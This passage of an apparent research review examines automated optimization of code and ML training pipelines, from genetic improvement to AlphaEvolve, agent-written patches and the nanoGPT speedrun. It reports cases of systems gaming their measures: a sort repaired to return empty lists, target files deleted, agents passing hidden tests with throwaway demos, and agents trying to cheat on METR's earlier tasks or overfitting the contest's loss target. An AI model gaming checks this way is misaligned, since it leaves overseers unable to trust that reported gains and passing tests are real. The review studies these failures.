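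The changes that spread most widely also had simple mechanisms. SwiGLU and RMSNorm, which keeps values in a stable range with less computation, both did well in the 2021 tests and are now part of the standard design that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline. Muon has few settings, and Wen and colleagues found that only its learning rate needed retuning as models grew, compared with four settings for AdamW. A short formula also makes it easier to work out how the settings should change with model size. Simple changes can still fail, though. Sigmoid attention, one of the simplest, did the most damage of the 19 changes that Tencent tested.

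## Case reports of broken unstated invariants

A change to a training pipeline can be fast, accurately measured and effective in larger models, and still break an unwritten property that the pipeline depends on. Researchers rarely measure how often this happens, partly because they would first need a list of these properties. Most of the evidence therefore comes from individual cases. These can show that a failure happens and how, but not how often, because few people report the searches that went well and nobody can report a failure that went unnoticed.

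### Three searches that met the written goal

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who use evolutionary search. The stories were chosen from 90 submissions for being surprising, so they can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur. In three of them, the missing requirement is easy to identify.

In the first case, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which is never out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

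Another search scored programs by how closely their output matched target files on disk. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. One of them had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave every program a perfect score when it found no target. The unstated requirement was that programs must not touch the harness's files.

The third search, by Robert Feldt in 1997, evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. A simulator penalized large forces on the plane and pilot. The search found braking forces so large that their value overflowed and the simulator recorded zero, which earned a perfect score. Nothing required the forces to stay within the range the simulator could represent.

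Each requirement is obvious and easy to check once someone has stated it. Lehman and colleagues report that in the program repair cases, better scoring rules or bans on certain behavior eventually led to working programs. But someone first had to notice the problem, and suspiciously perfect scores helped in at least two of these cases. A broken training pipeline may be harder to notice because it may show only a believable gain of 2%.

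### What a training pipeline relies on

The table lists properties that most training pipelines need and that a short trial can easily miss.

| Property | An edit that could break it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients are correct, as well as outputs | A fused kernel with a faulty backward pass | Compare gradients with the old code's, using inputs of uneven length |
| Validation data stays out of training | A cache shared by both data sets | Search the training batches for validation documents |
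| Data is well mixed, and masks hide the right tokens | A loader that gives every worker the same random seed | Log which documents each worker reads; change a hidden token and confirm that the output stays the same |
| Numbers remain stable over a long run | Lower precision in a sum | Track the size of the weights and the average rounding error |
| The same example gives the same result | A kernel that adds in a different order at each batch size | Run an example alone and in a full batch |
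| A stopped run can resume where it left off | An optimizer with new internal values that the checkpoint omits | Compare a resumed run with an uninterrupted one |
| Some memory is free | Storing more intermediate results | Record peak memory on the longest inputs |

A five-minute trial may never load a checkpoint or process the longest input. Memory efficiency is especially easy to sacrifice in a search for speed, as happened in 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels. People, not automated searches, caused the training failures described below.

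### Gradients that depended on text length

Gradient accumulation simulates a large batch on a GPU with too little memory for one. The pipeline processes several small batches in turn, adds up their gradients, and then updates the model. For example, Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* uses four batches of 8 in place of one batch of 32.

The two methods should give the same update, apart from rounding. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) explains why they often did not. The loss of a batch is the total loss on its tokens divided by the number of tokens. For two small batches with total losses *L*₁ and *L*₂ and token counts *m*₁ and *m*₂, the correct loss is

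(*L*₁ + *L*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

but widely used training code computed

½ (*L*₁/*m*₁ + *L*₂/*m*₂)

Suppose the first batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 3, and the second has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct loss is 2.1, but the faulty code gives 2.5, because each token in the short batch counts nine times as much as one in the long batch. The fix is to count the tokens in all the small batches first, then divide each batch's summed loss by that total.

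A researcher had noticed the discrepancy in 2021. Adding the gradients in 32-bit precision made no difference, which counted against rounding, a popular explanation. In October 2024, Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, removed the division by token count. The loss curves then matched, which showed that the division was the cause. Hugging Face corrected its training code within days.

The two formulas give the same result when the token counts are equal, so a test on texts of equal length would have passed. Unsloth warned that the error affected pretraining too, but pretraining runs that pack text into sequences of equal length would mostly have been unaffected. Similar mistakes still occur. DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* corrects code that scaled only one of two contributions to a gradient.

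### Rounding errors that add up

For more than two years, users reported that the loss could suddenly explode when they trained GPT-2, a small language model, with flash attention in BF16. Flash attention saves memory by computing attention in blocks. The failure came only after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced it to the rounding of the attention output *O*. For each row of *O*, the backward pass computes

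δ = sum of (d*O* × *O*)

where d*O* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *O*. Rounding made δ slightly too large on balance. The resulting errors also pushed the weights in similar directions at every step, so they accumulated instead of canceling out.

Computing *O* in 32-bit precision stopped the explosions. So did a different formula for δ that is equivalent in exact arithmetic.

A simplified calculation shows why a short test would probably pass. If each step adds an independent random error of typical size 1, the total after 6,600 steps is typically about √6,600, or 81. A constant bias of only 0.05 per step adds up to 330. A tolerance test of individual error sizes alone would hardly detect that bias. The average signed error is more informative, because over 3,600 independent values a bias of 0.05 would be three standard errors from zero.

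### Results that changed with batch size

An online language model can answer the same prompt differently even with random sampling turned off. Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that the main cause was variation in the number of requests on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). A busier server processes more requests in each batch, and many kernels add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which changes the rounding. A common explanation had been that the order changes because parallel calculations finish unpredictably. The lab released replacement kernels that give each request the same result in any batch.

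A search for faster kernels could easily make results depend on batch size, because the fastest way to split a sum often varies with batch size. Each version would be correct within the usual tolerance. The differences matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from answers it has generated. If the generating and training code assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer, the updates no longer match the model that produced it. Thinking Machines Lab found that this mismatch could make training unstable, and that training stayed stable when the probabilities agreed exactly. Other pipelines can tolerate small differences in exchange for speed, so an agent needs to know whether the pipeline it is editing requires exact agreement.

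### TrainCheck and rules learned from healthy runs

In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 88 training errors that produced no error message. About a third came from users' own code and another third from training frameworks.

The most expensive example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The pipeline split most layers across GPUs but kept a full copy of some small ones on each. A bug in the optimizer clipped the gradients of these small layers on the first GPU only, so the copies drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody noticed for 10 days. The damage appears when the copies are merged into one checkpoint, which in a small reproduction raised validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3% after 4,000. Jiang and colleagues also cite BloombergGPT, whose pipeline mistakenly applied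 weight decay to every parameter.

The tool TrainCheck learns rules from healthy training runs and checks them in new ones. It first records function calls and changes to the model and optimizer during short runs of trusted code. It then proposes rules from a few templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this call always changes the parameters". Next, it searches for a condition that separates the cases where a rule held from those where it failed. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

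TrainCheck needs the condition to catch the BLOOM error. The rule that weights match across GPUs failed 38 times for every time it held, so a filter based on frequency would have rejected it. TrainCheck inferred that the rule held for layers that the pipeline had not split. It needed only two GPUs to learn this rule, and no more than four GPUs or 100 training steps to learn any rule in the study.

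In tests on 20 real errors, TrainCheck caught 18 within one step of the fault. Monitors that tracked loss, accuracy and gradient size caught two. The errors TrainCheck caught included data-loading workers that all read the same examples and an input processor that kept only the first item of each batch. It missed a trainer that stopped too early and a function that saved a corrupted checkpoint. It also helped uncover six previously unknown bugs.

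On programs without known bugs, the false alarm rate was below 2% when TrainCheck had learned from five or six programs, and below 5% with two or three. But six programs can yield about 3,000 rules, so a low rate can still mean many false alarms. One faulty program set off 100 alarms, of which 52 were real. Of the false ones, 26 were raised because the program never called ReLU, which its model did not use.

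An agent that deliberately replaces an activation function would set off the same kind of alarm. Rules learned from the old pipeline are therefore most useful for edits that are meant to leave the output unchanged. For other edits, someone has to decide which violations are intentional.

TrainCheck slowed realistic training programs by less than 2% in most cases. It can't inspect kernels written in languages other than Python, or compiled code, which silently ignored a setting in one nanoGPT speedrun. It also compares fingerprints of tensors rather than their values, so it would probably have missed the rounding bias in flash attention. Checks before training can catch some other mistakes. *torchtest2* (2026) provides such checks for PyTorch models and tests which tools detect silent bugs planted in healthy models.

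### Performance patches written by agents

Agents already submit many performance patches to open-source projects. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 such patches by agents with 1,130 by people, submitted up to June 2026. Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' patches and 73.3% of the people's. Agents supported their patches with benchmarks less often, though the difference had disappeared by the end of the period. In both groups, only about half of the patches that reported some validation included a performance figure.

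*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar merge rate of 57% among 1,105 performance fixes that six agents submitted by October 2025. The remaining 43% is a poor measure of broken invariants, because no reason was given in the discussion of 61% of the rejected fixes, and a regression or incorrect result was mentioned for only 8%. Acceptance depended more on the project's history with agents than on the content of the fix.

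Agents' other patches do no better by this measure. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects rejected 46% of fixes of all kinds from four agents. However, *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) found that projects rejected agents' performance patches more often than agents' other patches, although projects accepted low-level optimizations relatively often.

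Reverts are an imperfect measure of mistakes because, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out, projects also undo changes during redesigns and routine maintenance. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) instead looks at later fixes to merged code. It cites a finding that projects modify agents' code less often than people's, but that a larger share of the modifications to agents' code correct mistakes.

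The most useful evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who tested 30 merged fixes at three workload sizes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine had no significant benefit or made the code slower. The researchers also generated new tests for the changed lines and compared the old and new outputs. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the program's behavior in ways their descriptions did not mention. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs it was supposed to handle.

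One patch sped up a lookup, which then missed keys that a user had inserted in descending order. Another patch computed covariance in a single pass and had a relative error of 0.13 on data shifted by a million, similar to the variance mistake in GPT-5.5's kernels. The patches' own tests ran a median of 89% of the relevant changed lines, but not with the inputs that exposed these faults.

The closest figure in these studies to a failure rate for unstated invariants is 14 in 30. It does not represent agents' patches in general, because the team chose fixes that were practical to rebuild and test, and newer agents may do better.

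### Whether agents can infer the missing requirement

Older searches such as GenProg had no information about the purpose of a sorting program beyond its tests. An agent can also read the function's name, comments and documentation. It would probably identify the requirement that sorting preserve the list's contents, and it could write the missing test itself. This is a good reason to expect agents to break fewer well-known invariants than random edits do.

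Reading helps less when nobody has recorded the requirement. *TestJack* (2026) defines a task's implicit requirements as those that follow from the task and the documented behavior of the code. From those sources, an agent could infer that a faster data loader must still deliver every document. It could hardly have inferred that flash attention needed unbiased rounding errors, since experts spent two years looking for the cause of the failure.

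Agents also have trouble with requirements that are written down. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested how well four coding agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could turn written specifications into checks. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. Some checks missed violations, and others were stricter than the specification and rejected correct programs.

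Agents may also test the wrong thing, or work toward the measured goal even when they can infer the intended one. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75.3% of the unsuccessful runs it examined, the agent had skipped the relevant check or tested a stand-in for the code that users would run. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could use the hidden tests during their work passed them with a throwaway demo and left the requested library unused or missing.

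Better tools and rules can reduce some of these problems. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents often edited code before reading what it depended on, and changed more than the user had asked for. Combining permission rules with purpose-built tools cut such behavior by up to 52% without hurting task performance.

*TestJack* looks for a test where the reference code meets a genuine requirement and the agent's code doesn't. As another safeguard, an engineer could ask a second agent to look for such a test before accepting an output-preserving edit, with the old pipeline as the reference. The search could start with gradients on uneven inputs, a resumed run and the longest sequence the pipeline has to handle.

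## Search results that reached production systems

Deployment can reveal things about a search result that benchmarks and audits can't, because the code runs on inputs and machines that the harness never covered and other people have to maintain it. Some search results have been in everyday use for decades. ATLAS and FFTW tune numerical libraries on users' own machines, and GCC's developers built the GNU superoptimizer's findings into their compiler. Several later cases have figures for both the part that changed and the whole system, and the two figures often differ widely.

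### Bowtie2 and one scanner's data

Bowtie2 finds where short fragments of DNA, called reads, belong in a reference genome. William Langdon and Mark Harman used genetic improvement to speed up its more than 50,000 lines of C++. They scored variants of the program on reads of 36 bases (DNA letters) from one type of scanner at the Broad Institute. The search took about a day of processor time and changed seven lines. On reads the search had not used, the new version ran more than 70 times as fast as the original on average and found very slightly better matches.

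The result had passed a held-out test, but the held-out reads came from the same kind of scanner and had the same length and format. In *Performance of genetic programming optimised Bowtie2 on genome comparison and analytic testing*, Langdon (2015) tried the changes on eight synthetic benchmarks with reads of 100 to 400 bases. Half used paired reads, which come from the two ends of a longer strand. The gains ranged from 8% to 46%. Real paired reads of 36 bases from a cancer institute gave a 26% gain, so read length alone doesn't explain the difference. Langdon also notes that nobody had optimized the original Bowtie2 for the short single reads used in the search, which made it an easy baseline to beat.

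The new version was faster but somewhat less accurate. It placed up to about half a percentage point fewer of the shortest benchmark reads correctly. For single reads of 400 bases, the share placed correctly fell from 98.77% to 96.50%. The share that was wrong or missing therefore nearly tripled, while speed rose by 8%.

Bowtie2's developers made more than 700 changes over the next two and a half years. Their May 2014 release included three of the seven lines, though they may not have known about the search. If they found these changes independently, that is unusually good evidence that the changes were worth making. Langdon then added the other four lines to the new release. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, the seven changes had sped up the 2011 release by 22%, and the remaining four sped up the 2014 release by 36%, so the gain persisted after a lot of rewriting by other people.

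### BarraCUDA, from kernel to release

BarraCUDA does the same job on GPUs. *Improving CUDA DNA Analysis Software with Genetic Programming* (Langdon, Lam and colleagues, 2015) reported that genetic improvement had made one critical kernel more than 100 times as fast. *Genetically improved BarraCUDA* (Langdon and Lam, 2017) describes the search and reports measurements of the whole program. The search evolved 1,000 variants over 50 generations and ran each on about 160,000 reads. Only variants that were faster than the original and gave equivalent answers could become parents. The team then tested the best variant from the last generation on millions of reads that the search had not used.

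The released program was 2.3 to 3.1 times as fast as the previous version on pairs of 36-base reads, depending on the GPU. On pairs of 100-base reads, it was zero to 13% faster. Reads of about 100 bases mattered more because 101 was the most common length in the 1000 Genomes Project, the source of the short reads.

The new kernel handles reads that match the genome simply in a quick first pass and leaves the rest to the older, slower code. Long reads are less likely to match this way. If each base had a 1% chance of differing from the reference, about 70% of 36-base reads would match exactly, but only 37% of 100-base reads would. Noisy data would reduce the benefit further.

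People did much of the work. They wrote the code that the search grafted into the kernel, and changed the rest of the program by hand to call the kernel. The search had produced separate versions for two GPU models, and the team merged them because a single version is easier to support. They released it in March 2015 and have maintained it in the ordinary way since. *1000 Downloads of Genetically Improved DNA Analysis Software* (Langdon, 2016, slides) reports 1,068 downloads in ten months and mentions commercial use. Downloads don't show how much time users saved, but they do show that people chose to install a program containing an evolved kernel.

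### AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev is a trained agent that writes sorting routines by playing a single-player game, in which it adds one machine instruction at a time and earns rewards for correct and fast programs. Mankowitz and colleagues (2023) report that its routines for sorting exactly three, four or five numbers became part of LLVM's standard C++ library. The library uses them as building blocks for sorting longer lists.

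Correctness is easier to establish for a routine that sorts a few integers than for most code. A routine that only compares and moves numbers treats 1, 2, 3 the same way as 10, 20, 30, so only their relative order needs testing. Five numbers have only 541 possible orders, counting ties, so a test harness can try them all. Equal integers are also interchangeable, so replacing the sort can't break programs that rely on the order in which the old one left equal items, as sometimes happens with other data.

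The gain in speed shrinks quickly as lists get longer. *AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms* reports that the new routines cut sorting time from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds for five integers, from 10.5 to 9.5 for sixteen, and from 61.4 to 60.8 for 262,144. These must be times per number, since no processor could sort the longest list in 61 nanoseconds, and the saving falls from 71% to 1%. DeepMind's summary, quoted by ericjmorey on the forum Lemmy, gives up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for those of more than 250,000 elements. Sorting a long list is mostly splitting it into ever smaller parts, and the new routines do little of that work.

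A program that spends a tenth of its time sorting long lists would save under 0.2% of its running time. The library's many users test its correctness far more extensively than DeepMind could have, but hardly any of them would notice if a gain that small disappeared.

### How AlphaEvolve's proposals become production code

An engineer who uses AlphaEvolve marks the parts of a program that the search may change. Gemini models then propose edits, each with a passage of existing code and its replacement. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, a smaller model supplies many ideas quickly, and a larger one occasionally supplies better ones. The evaluator can start with tests that need little compute and run the more demanding ones only on programs that pass.

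If the database of earlier programs kept only the highest scorers, the prompts drawn from it would soon fill up with near copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, a May 2026 application to code that computes on encrypted data, names two ways to prevent this. Island models evolve several populations separately. MAP-Elites groups programs by properties such as length and complexity and keeps good programs of each kind, so an unusual program can survive without having the highest score overall.

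Google's most valuable published result from AlphaEvolve is a short rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centers. A machine can run out of one resource while still having plenty of another. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 5 cores and 40 GB free, and machine B has 5 cores and 10 GB. Placing the job on A would leave only one core to use the remaining 32 GB, so most of that memory would go to waste. Placing it on B leaves A's memory available for a job that needs it. AlphaEvolve searched for a formula that scores each machine by the resources it has free and those the job requires.

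The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google then tested the rule on newer workloads that the search had not used, and deployed it across its data centers. Measurements after the release matched the simulator's results. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, a figure that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) also cites. It had been in use for over a year when Google announced it in May 2025.

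This is stronger evidence than most of the other cases provide, because Google measured the gain on the whole system after release. The engineers also considered a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but preferred the rule partly because people can read it, debug it and predict what it will do.

### The kernel's share of Gemini's training time

The other well-known result is a faster matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini. The kernel processes its matrices in tiles, like the blocks in ATLAS, and AlphaEvolve looked for a rule that picks a good tile size for each input shape. Engineers used half of a set of real input shapes for the search and the other half for testing. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

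Amdahl's law, run backwards, gives the kernel's share of the training time. If the share is *p* and the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, then

*p* × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

so *p* is about 5.3%. If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, *p* is 4.3%. The 1% is a rounded figure, and any value from 0.5% to 1.5% would put the share between roughly 2% and 8%. The estimate also assumes that the average over input shapes reflects how often training uses each shape, and that nothing else runs while the kernel does. If some of its work overlaps with communication between chips, its actual share could be larger.

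Matrix multiplication as a whole normally takes up much more than 5% of a training run, so this was probably one specialized kernel among several. Still, 1% of a $100 million run is $1 million, and Google says the search took days instead of the months engineers would have needed.

AlphaEvolve sped up a FlashAttention kernel, used to run trained models on GPUs, by 32%, and experts confirmed that the new code was correct for all inputs. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, and the chip's designers checked that change. The software that turns such designs into hardware would have found the same improvement by itself, so AlphaEvolve's edit would have had almost no effect on the finished chip.

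### Meta's KernelEvolve

Meta runs its recommendation models on chips from several manufacturers and its own accelerators, so it needs versions of the same kernels for each. *KernelEvolve* searches a graph of candidate kernels and adds relevant material from a knowledge base to the model's prompts. This material matters most for Meta's own chips, which were absent from the models' training data. The agent produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operator and platform that the team tried, and cut development time from weeks to hours. Meta reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times on production workloads.

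The "100% correctness" figure is a pass rate on tests, and the KernelBench audits found that many kernels that had passed the original tests were wrong. The speedups also vary so widely that the baselines probably differed a lot in quality. A 17-fold gain is more likely over a general-purpose fallback than over code that a specialist had tuned for months.

For Meta, the number of kernels may matter more than the speed of any one of them. A single missing operator can prevent a model from running on a new chip or force part of its work onto a slower processor. A working kernel for that operator can greatly improve the whole system, so its speedup over existing code is a poor measure of its value.

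### Together AI's compiler

Together AI, a company that hosts open models, released the Together Compiler on November 4, 2026. Its agents rewrite and fuse the kernels in a model's forward pass, the computation that produces the output. Together AI's *Polymorphic Inference* describes this as continuous tuning, because models, traffic and chips keep changing. *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents can evaluate hundreds of candidates in one run, and that the company aims to have a new model running faster within 24 hours of its release.

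Together AI's largest figure is 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X, but a smaller one, from NVIDIA's B200, is more informative. *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* compares the agents' code with the company's own megakernels, hand-written programs that each run a whole forward pass as a single kernel. The agents' code raised the speed of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 1,649 to 2,118 tokens per second, a gain of 28%. The baseline was expert work, and the measurement covers the whole model, so the gain doesn't need to be discounted for parts that weren't sped up. However, the result covers only one small model on one chip, and the running time of larger models is divided differently.

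An engineer has to approve every change before it reaches production, however well it did in testing. Cross notes that the company has not published how this review works, and that nobody has published an independent test of the speedups. Because of this review, the compiler's record in production will reflect the work of both the agents and the reviewers.

Other recent systems divide the work in a similar way. In infer-forge, an agent system for engineering the software that serves models, people decide which tasks to accept or abandon and what to release (LMSYS, 2026). AMD's *GEAK v4* describes a more automated design, in which ordinary code controls the loop, the budget and the verification, while agents analyze, write and benchmark the kernels. Finally, an agent that did not write the kernels remeasures the result against the true baseline.

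### Local gains and system gains

Expressed as running time saved, the cases are easier to compare.

| Search result | Narrow measurement | Time saved | Broader measurement | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowtie2 | Single 36-base reads from one type of scanner | 99% | Eight other benchmarks | 7% to 32% |
| BarraCUDA | One kernel | 99% | Whole program, 36-base pairs | 57% to 67% |
| BarraCUDA | One kernel | 99% | Whole program, 100-base pairs | 0% to 12% |
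| AlphaDev | Lists of five integers | 71% | Lists of over 250,000 numbers | 1% to 2% |
| AlphaEvolve | One training kernel | 19% | Gemini training | 1% |

The broader figure is usually much smaller, for two reasons. The savings from AlphaEvolve's kernel shrank because the kernel was a small part of the work. Bowtie2's shrank because the data changed, although both measurements covered the whole program. Both causes reduced BarraCUDA's savings. Profiling the system would have predicted the first kind of loss before the search began. Detecting the second requires data from other sources, because a random sample of the original data won't reveal it.

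AlphaEvolve's 1% gain came from one kernel in a heavily optimized pipeline, and it is small mostly because the search was allowed to change so little of the run. AI Infra Summit (2026), in an editorial promoting a compiler, is too harsh when it cites this result as an example of an "underwhelming" record of turning kernel gains into faster models.

Even when measured on whole models, the gain from one edit can depend heavily on the model and the number format. Baseten, another company that hosts models, tested the same kernel optimization in two low-precision formats, 8-bit FP8 and 4-bit NVFP4. It cut the running time of the image generator Qwen-Image by 15.8% in FP8 but only 1.3% in NVFP4. On another image model, FLUX.2, it cut running time by 1.3% in FP8 and 1.1% in NVFP4.

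Large gains for a whole system are most likely when the slow part takes up most of the running time, as with BarraCUDA's short reads, or when the starting point is poor, as with *InfraRSI*'s 2.75-fold speedup. On systems that specialists have already tuned, the best-documented gains from a single search are around 1%. Together AI's 28% gain is an exception, in which the agents could rewrite the entire forward pass.

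### Why deployment reports look better than deployment

Companies choose which results to announce, and they have little reason to describe a search that found nothing or a kernel they withdrew after a week. Published results therefore overstate the typical gain, even if every number is accurate. Suppose a company runs ten searches whose real gains are spread evenly between 0% and 2%. The average gain is 1%, but if the company publishes only the best one, that figure will be about 1.8% on average. Re-validating the published result wouldn't correct this, because the gain is real, so readers would need to know about the other nine searches.

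LinkedIn's report that 28 of 100 pipelines improved is valuable because it gives a denominator, which the headline figures for AlphaEvolve, KernelEvolve and the Together Compiler lack. The number of failures after release is even harder to find. Bowtie2 and BarraCUDA are better documented than the commercial systems, since anyone can download their code and repeat the measurements, and the searches' own developers reported the unflattering results on longer reads.

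Outsiders can rarely repeat the companies' measurements. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which describes a rival system, notes that AlphaEvolve is closed and that only a handful of industrial labs have enough computing power to reproduce its results. LMSYS has not released infer-forge's code either, because the code depends too much on internal systems, but it has published the method for others to rebuild. There is no particular reason to doubt Google's 0.7%, since the company has a strong incentive to measure its data centers' capacity correctly, but that incentive doesn't give it a reason to publish everything.

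Human review also makes production records understate how often an agent's changes are faulty. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 10 of them faulty, and engineers reject 8 of the faulty ones and 20 of the sound ones. They release 72 changes, of which 2 are faulty, or about 3%. Without review, the agent would have released all 100, and 10% would have been faulty. Readers could estimate that second rate only if the company published how many changes its engineers rejected and why.

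Besides catching errors, reviewers can make search results simpler or more general before they go into use. Langdon's team merged two evolved kernels into one that they could support, and the developers who worked with Souper turned 40 narrow findings into general compiler rules. An agent that commits its own winning changes directly to a training pipeline would skip this step, and the pipeline could slowly fill up with special cases that are each correct and fast but that nobody on the team understands.

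## Agents on small pretraining benchmarks

Public benchmarks for training small language models provide some of the information missing from companies' reports. Anyone can rerun the code, and some organizers publish every trial, including those that brought no improvement. The two best-known benchmarks are Karpathy's autoresearch and the nanoGPT speedrun.

### Autoresearch

Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, which the agent may not change. The second is the training script, and the agent may change anything in it, including the architecture, optimizer and batch size. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a person edits.

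Each trial trains a model for five minutes on one GPU, not counting startup and compilation. The score is validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Unlike loss per token, this score allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. In his announcement, quoted in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List), Karpathy describes an agent that loops without supervision and commits its changes to the script as it finds settings with a lower loss.

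The best-known run took about 700 experiments, or about 58 hours of training, and kept about 20 changes. The search used a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model, and the time needed to match the quality of GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

This is good evidence of a real gain, because the search did not use the larger model. The search also kept more changes than the six or so that luck alone would have produced in 700 trials.

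However, the agent kept each change based on one short run, without repeating it on new seeds. Nobody gave a random search or an ordinary tuning program the same 700 trials, so the result doesn't show how much the agent's judgment contributed. The 11% figure covers all 20 changes together, and some of them may do nothing. The five-minute limit also favors changes that suit the GPU used in the search, because a script that runs faster on that GPU completes more training steps.

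Later work on the same task shows how noise can end up in a list of discoveries. *AutoScientists* (2026) has teams of agents work on architecture, schedule and optimizer at the same time. It lists seven improvements, but one is a "noise-floor recalibration" of the starting program, which appears to correct that program's score without changing the training code.

### The nanoGPT speedrun and its 77 records

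Contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun compete to train a 124-million-parameter model in the least time. They use eight H100 GPUs and train until the model's loss on a held-out sample of web text reaches 3.28. Each new record builds on the code of the last one. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

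Agents first tried to reproduce records that people had set. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code behind one record and asked them to reproduce the next, with help ranging from no hints to detailed descriptions. Agents built on models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered little of the speedup without hints and struggled even with detailed ones. Less than a year later, the official history listed new records credited to agents.

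In April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, classified the 77 records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new library or adapting a known schedule, made training about 21 times as fast. Deep ideas and breakthroughs, including the Muon optimizer, contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6. An agent with no deep ideas could therefore still have contributed a lot, especially early on. Later contributors had to invent more. A third of the records after the first 20 used an invented idea, compared with one of the first 20.

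Four records, all from late 2025 and early 2026, are each credited to an agent and a person. Hiverge improved distributed training, Locus fused the loss calculation into one kernel, and Aster improved how kernels access memory. Station changed the learning-rate schedule and trained on short sequences first. It also found a bug that people had missed for months: the compiled code was silently ignoring window_size, the setting that controls how much earlier text the model's attention can cover. While the bug was present, any trial that changed only this setting would have measured only noise.

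Station's discovery shows that an agent can notice when an unstated invariant has been broken, as well as break one itself. METR rated none of the agents' four ideas as deep, but it didn't rate most of the recent human records as deep either, and four ideas are too few to show a difference between agents and humans. The history also omits how much the human partners directed the agents, how much computing they used and how many attempts failed.

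### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

In July 2026, METR reported an experiment that counted the failures. It gave six models up to $10,000 each, including GPU costs, to improve record 78, which trains the benchmark's model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had up to five days and 32 GPUs, and could run experiments in parallel. METR told the agents to try each idea with a few runs and confirm the promising ideas with eight.

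The agents could edit the model and the training loop, but not the timer or the scoring code. The edited model had to return its raw predictions, and protected code calculated the loss from them. A check made sure that the model was untrained when the clock started. METR added these protections after agents tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task.

After each search, METR reran every version reported as an improvement at least 40 times, along with the three best versions from each $500 of spending. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had logged steady progress, but those gains were noise, and their final code was no faster than the original. The other four models had made real gains. Opus 4.8 achieved a saving of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which METR equates to one or two human contributions.

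METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the main changes by these two models were fit to merge. The table shows two changes the maintainer would accept and two they would reject.

| Model | Change | Saving in the agent's log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorten the schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390 and give the last, long-context stage a larger share of them | 0.6% to 0.8% | Accept |
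| GPT-5.5 | Rewrite the data loader to fill its memory buffers one document at a time | 0.4% | Accept |
| Opus 4.8 | Train past the end of the schedule and stop as soon as the loss reaches the target | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating the feed-forward layers once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |

GPT-5.5 found the slow data loader by studying step times in its own logs, much as an engineer would. The maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the changes. The two rejected changes overfit the harness by relying on the contest ending at a loss of exactly 3.28, while an ordinary training run has no such endpoint. Freezing some layers late in training can be a reasonable technique, but these versions depended too closely on the target.

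The maintainer would merge seven of the ten changes, but the rejected ones included some of the largest. Only about 60% of Opus 4.8's confirmed speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's was mergeable, leaving savings of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. Most of the agents' effort went into what the maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely combinations of a few settings. The maintainer thought such changes were less useful for other models.

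The savings logged for Opus 4.8's five changes add up to about 1.95%, but the final measured saving was about a quarter lower. The savings logged for GPT-5.5's five changes add up to about 1.65%, and the final measured saving was about two fifths lower. Noise probably explains much of the difference, though some of the changes may also have overlapped.

### The expenditure horizon

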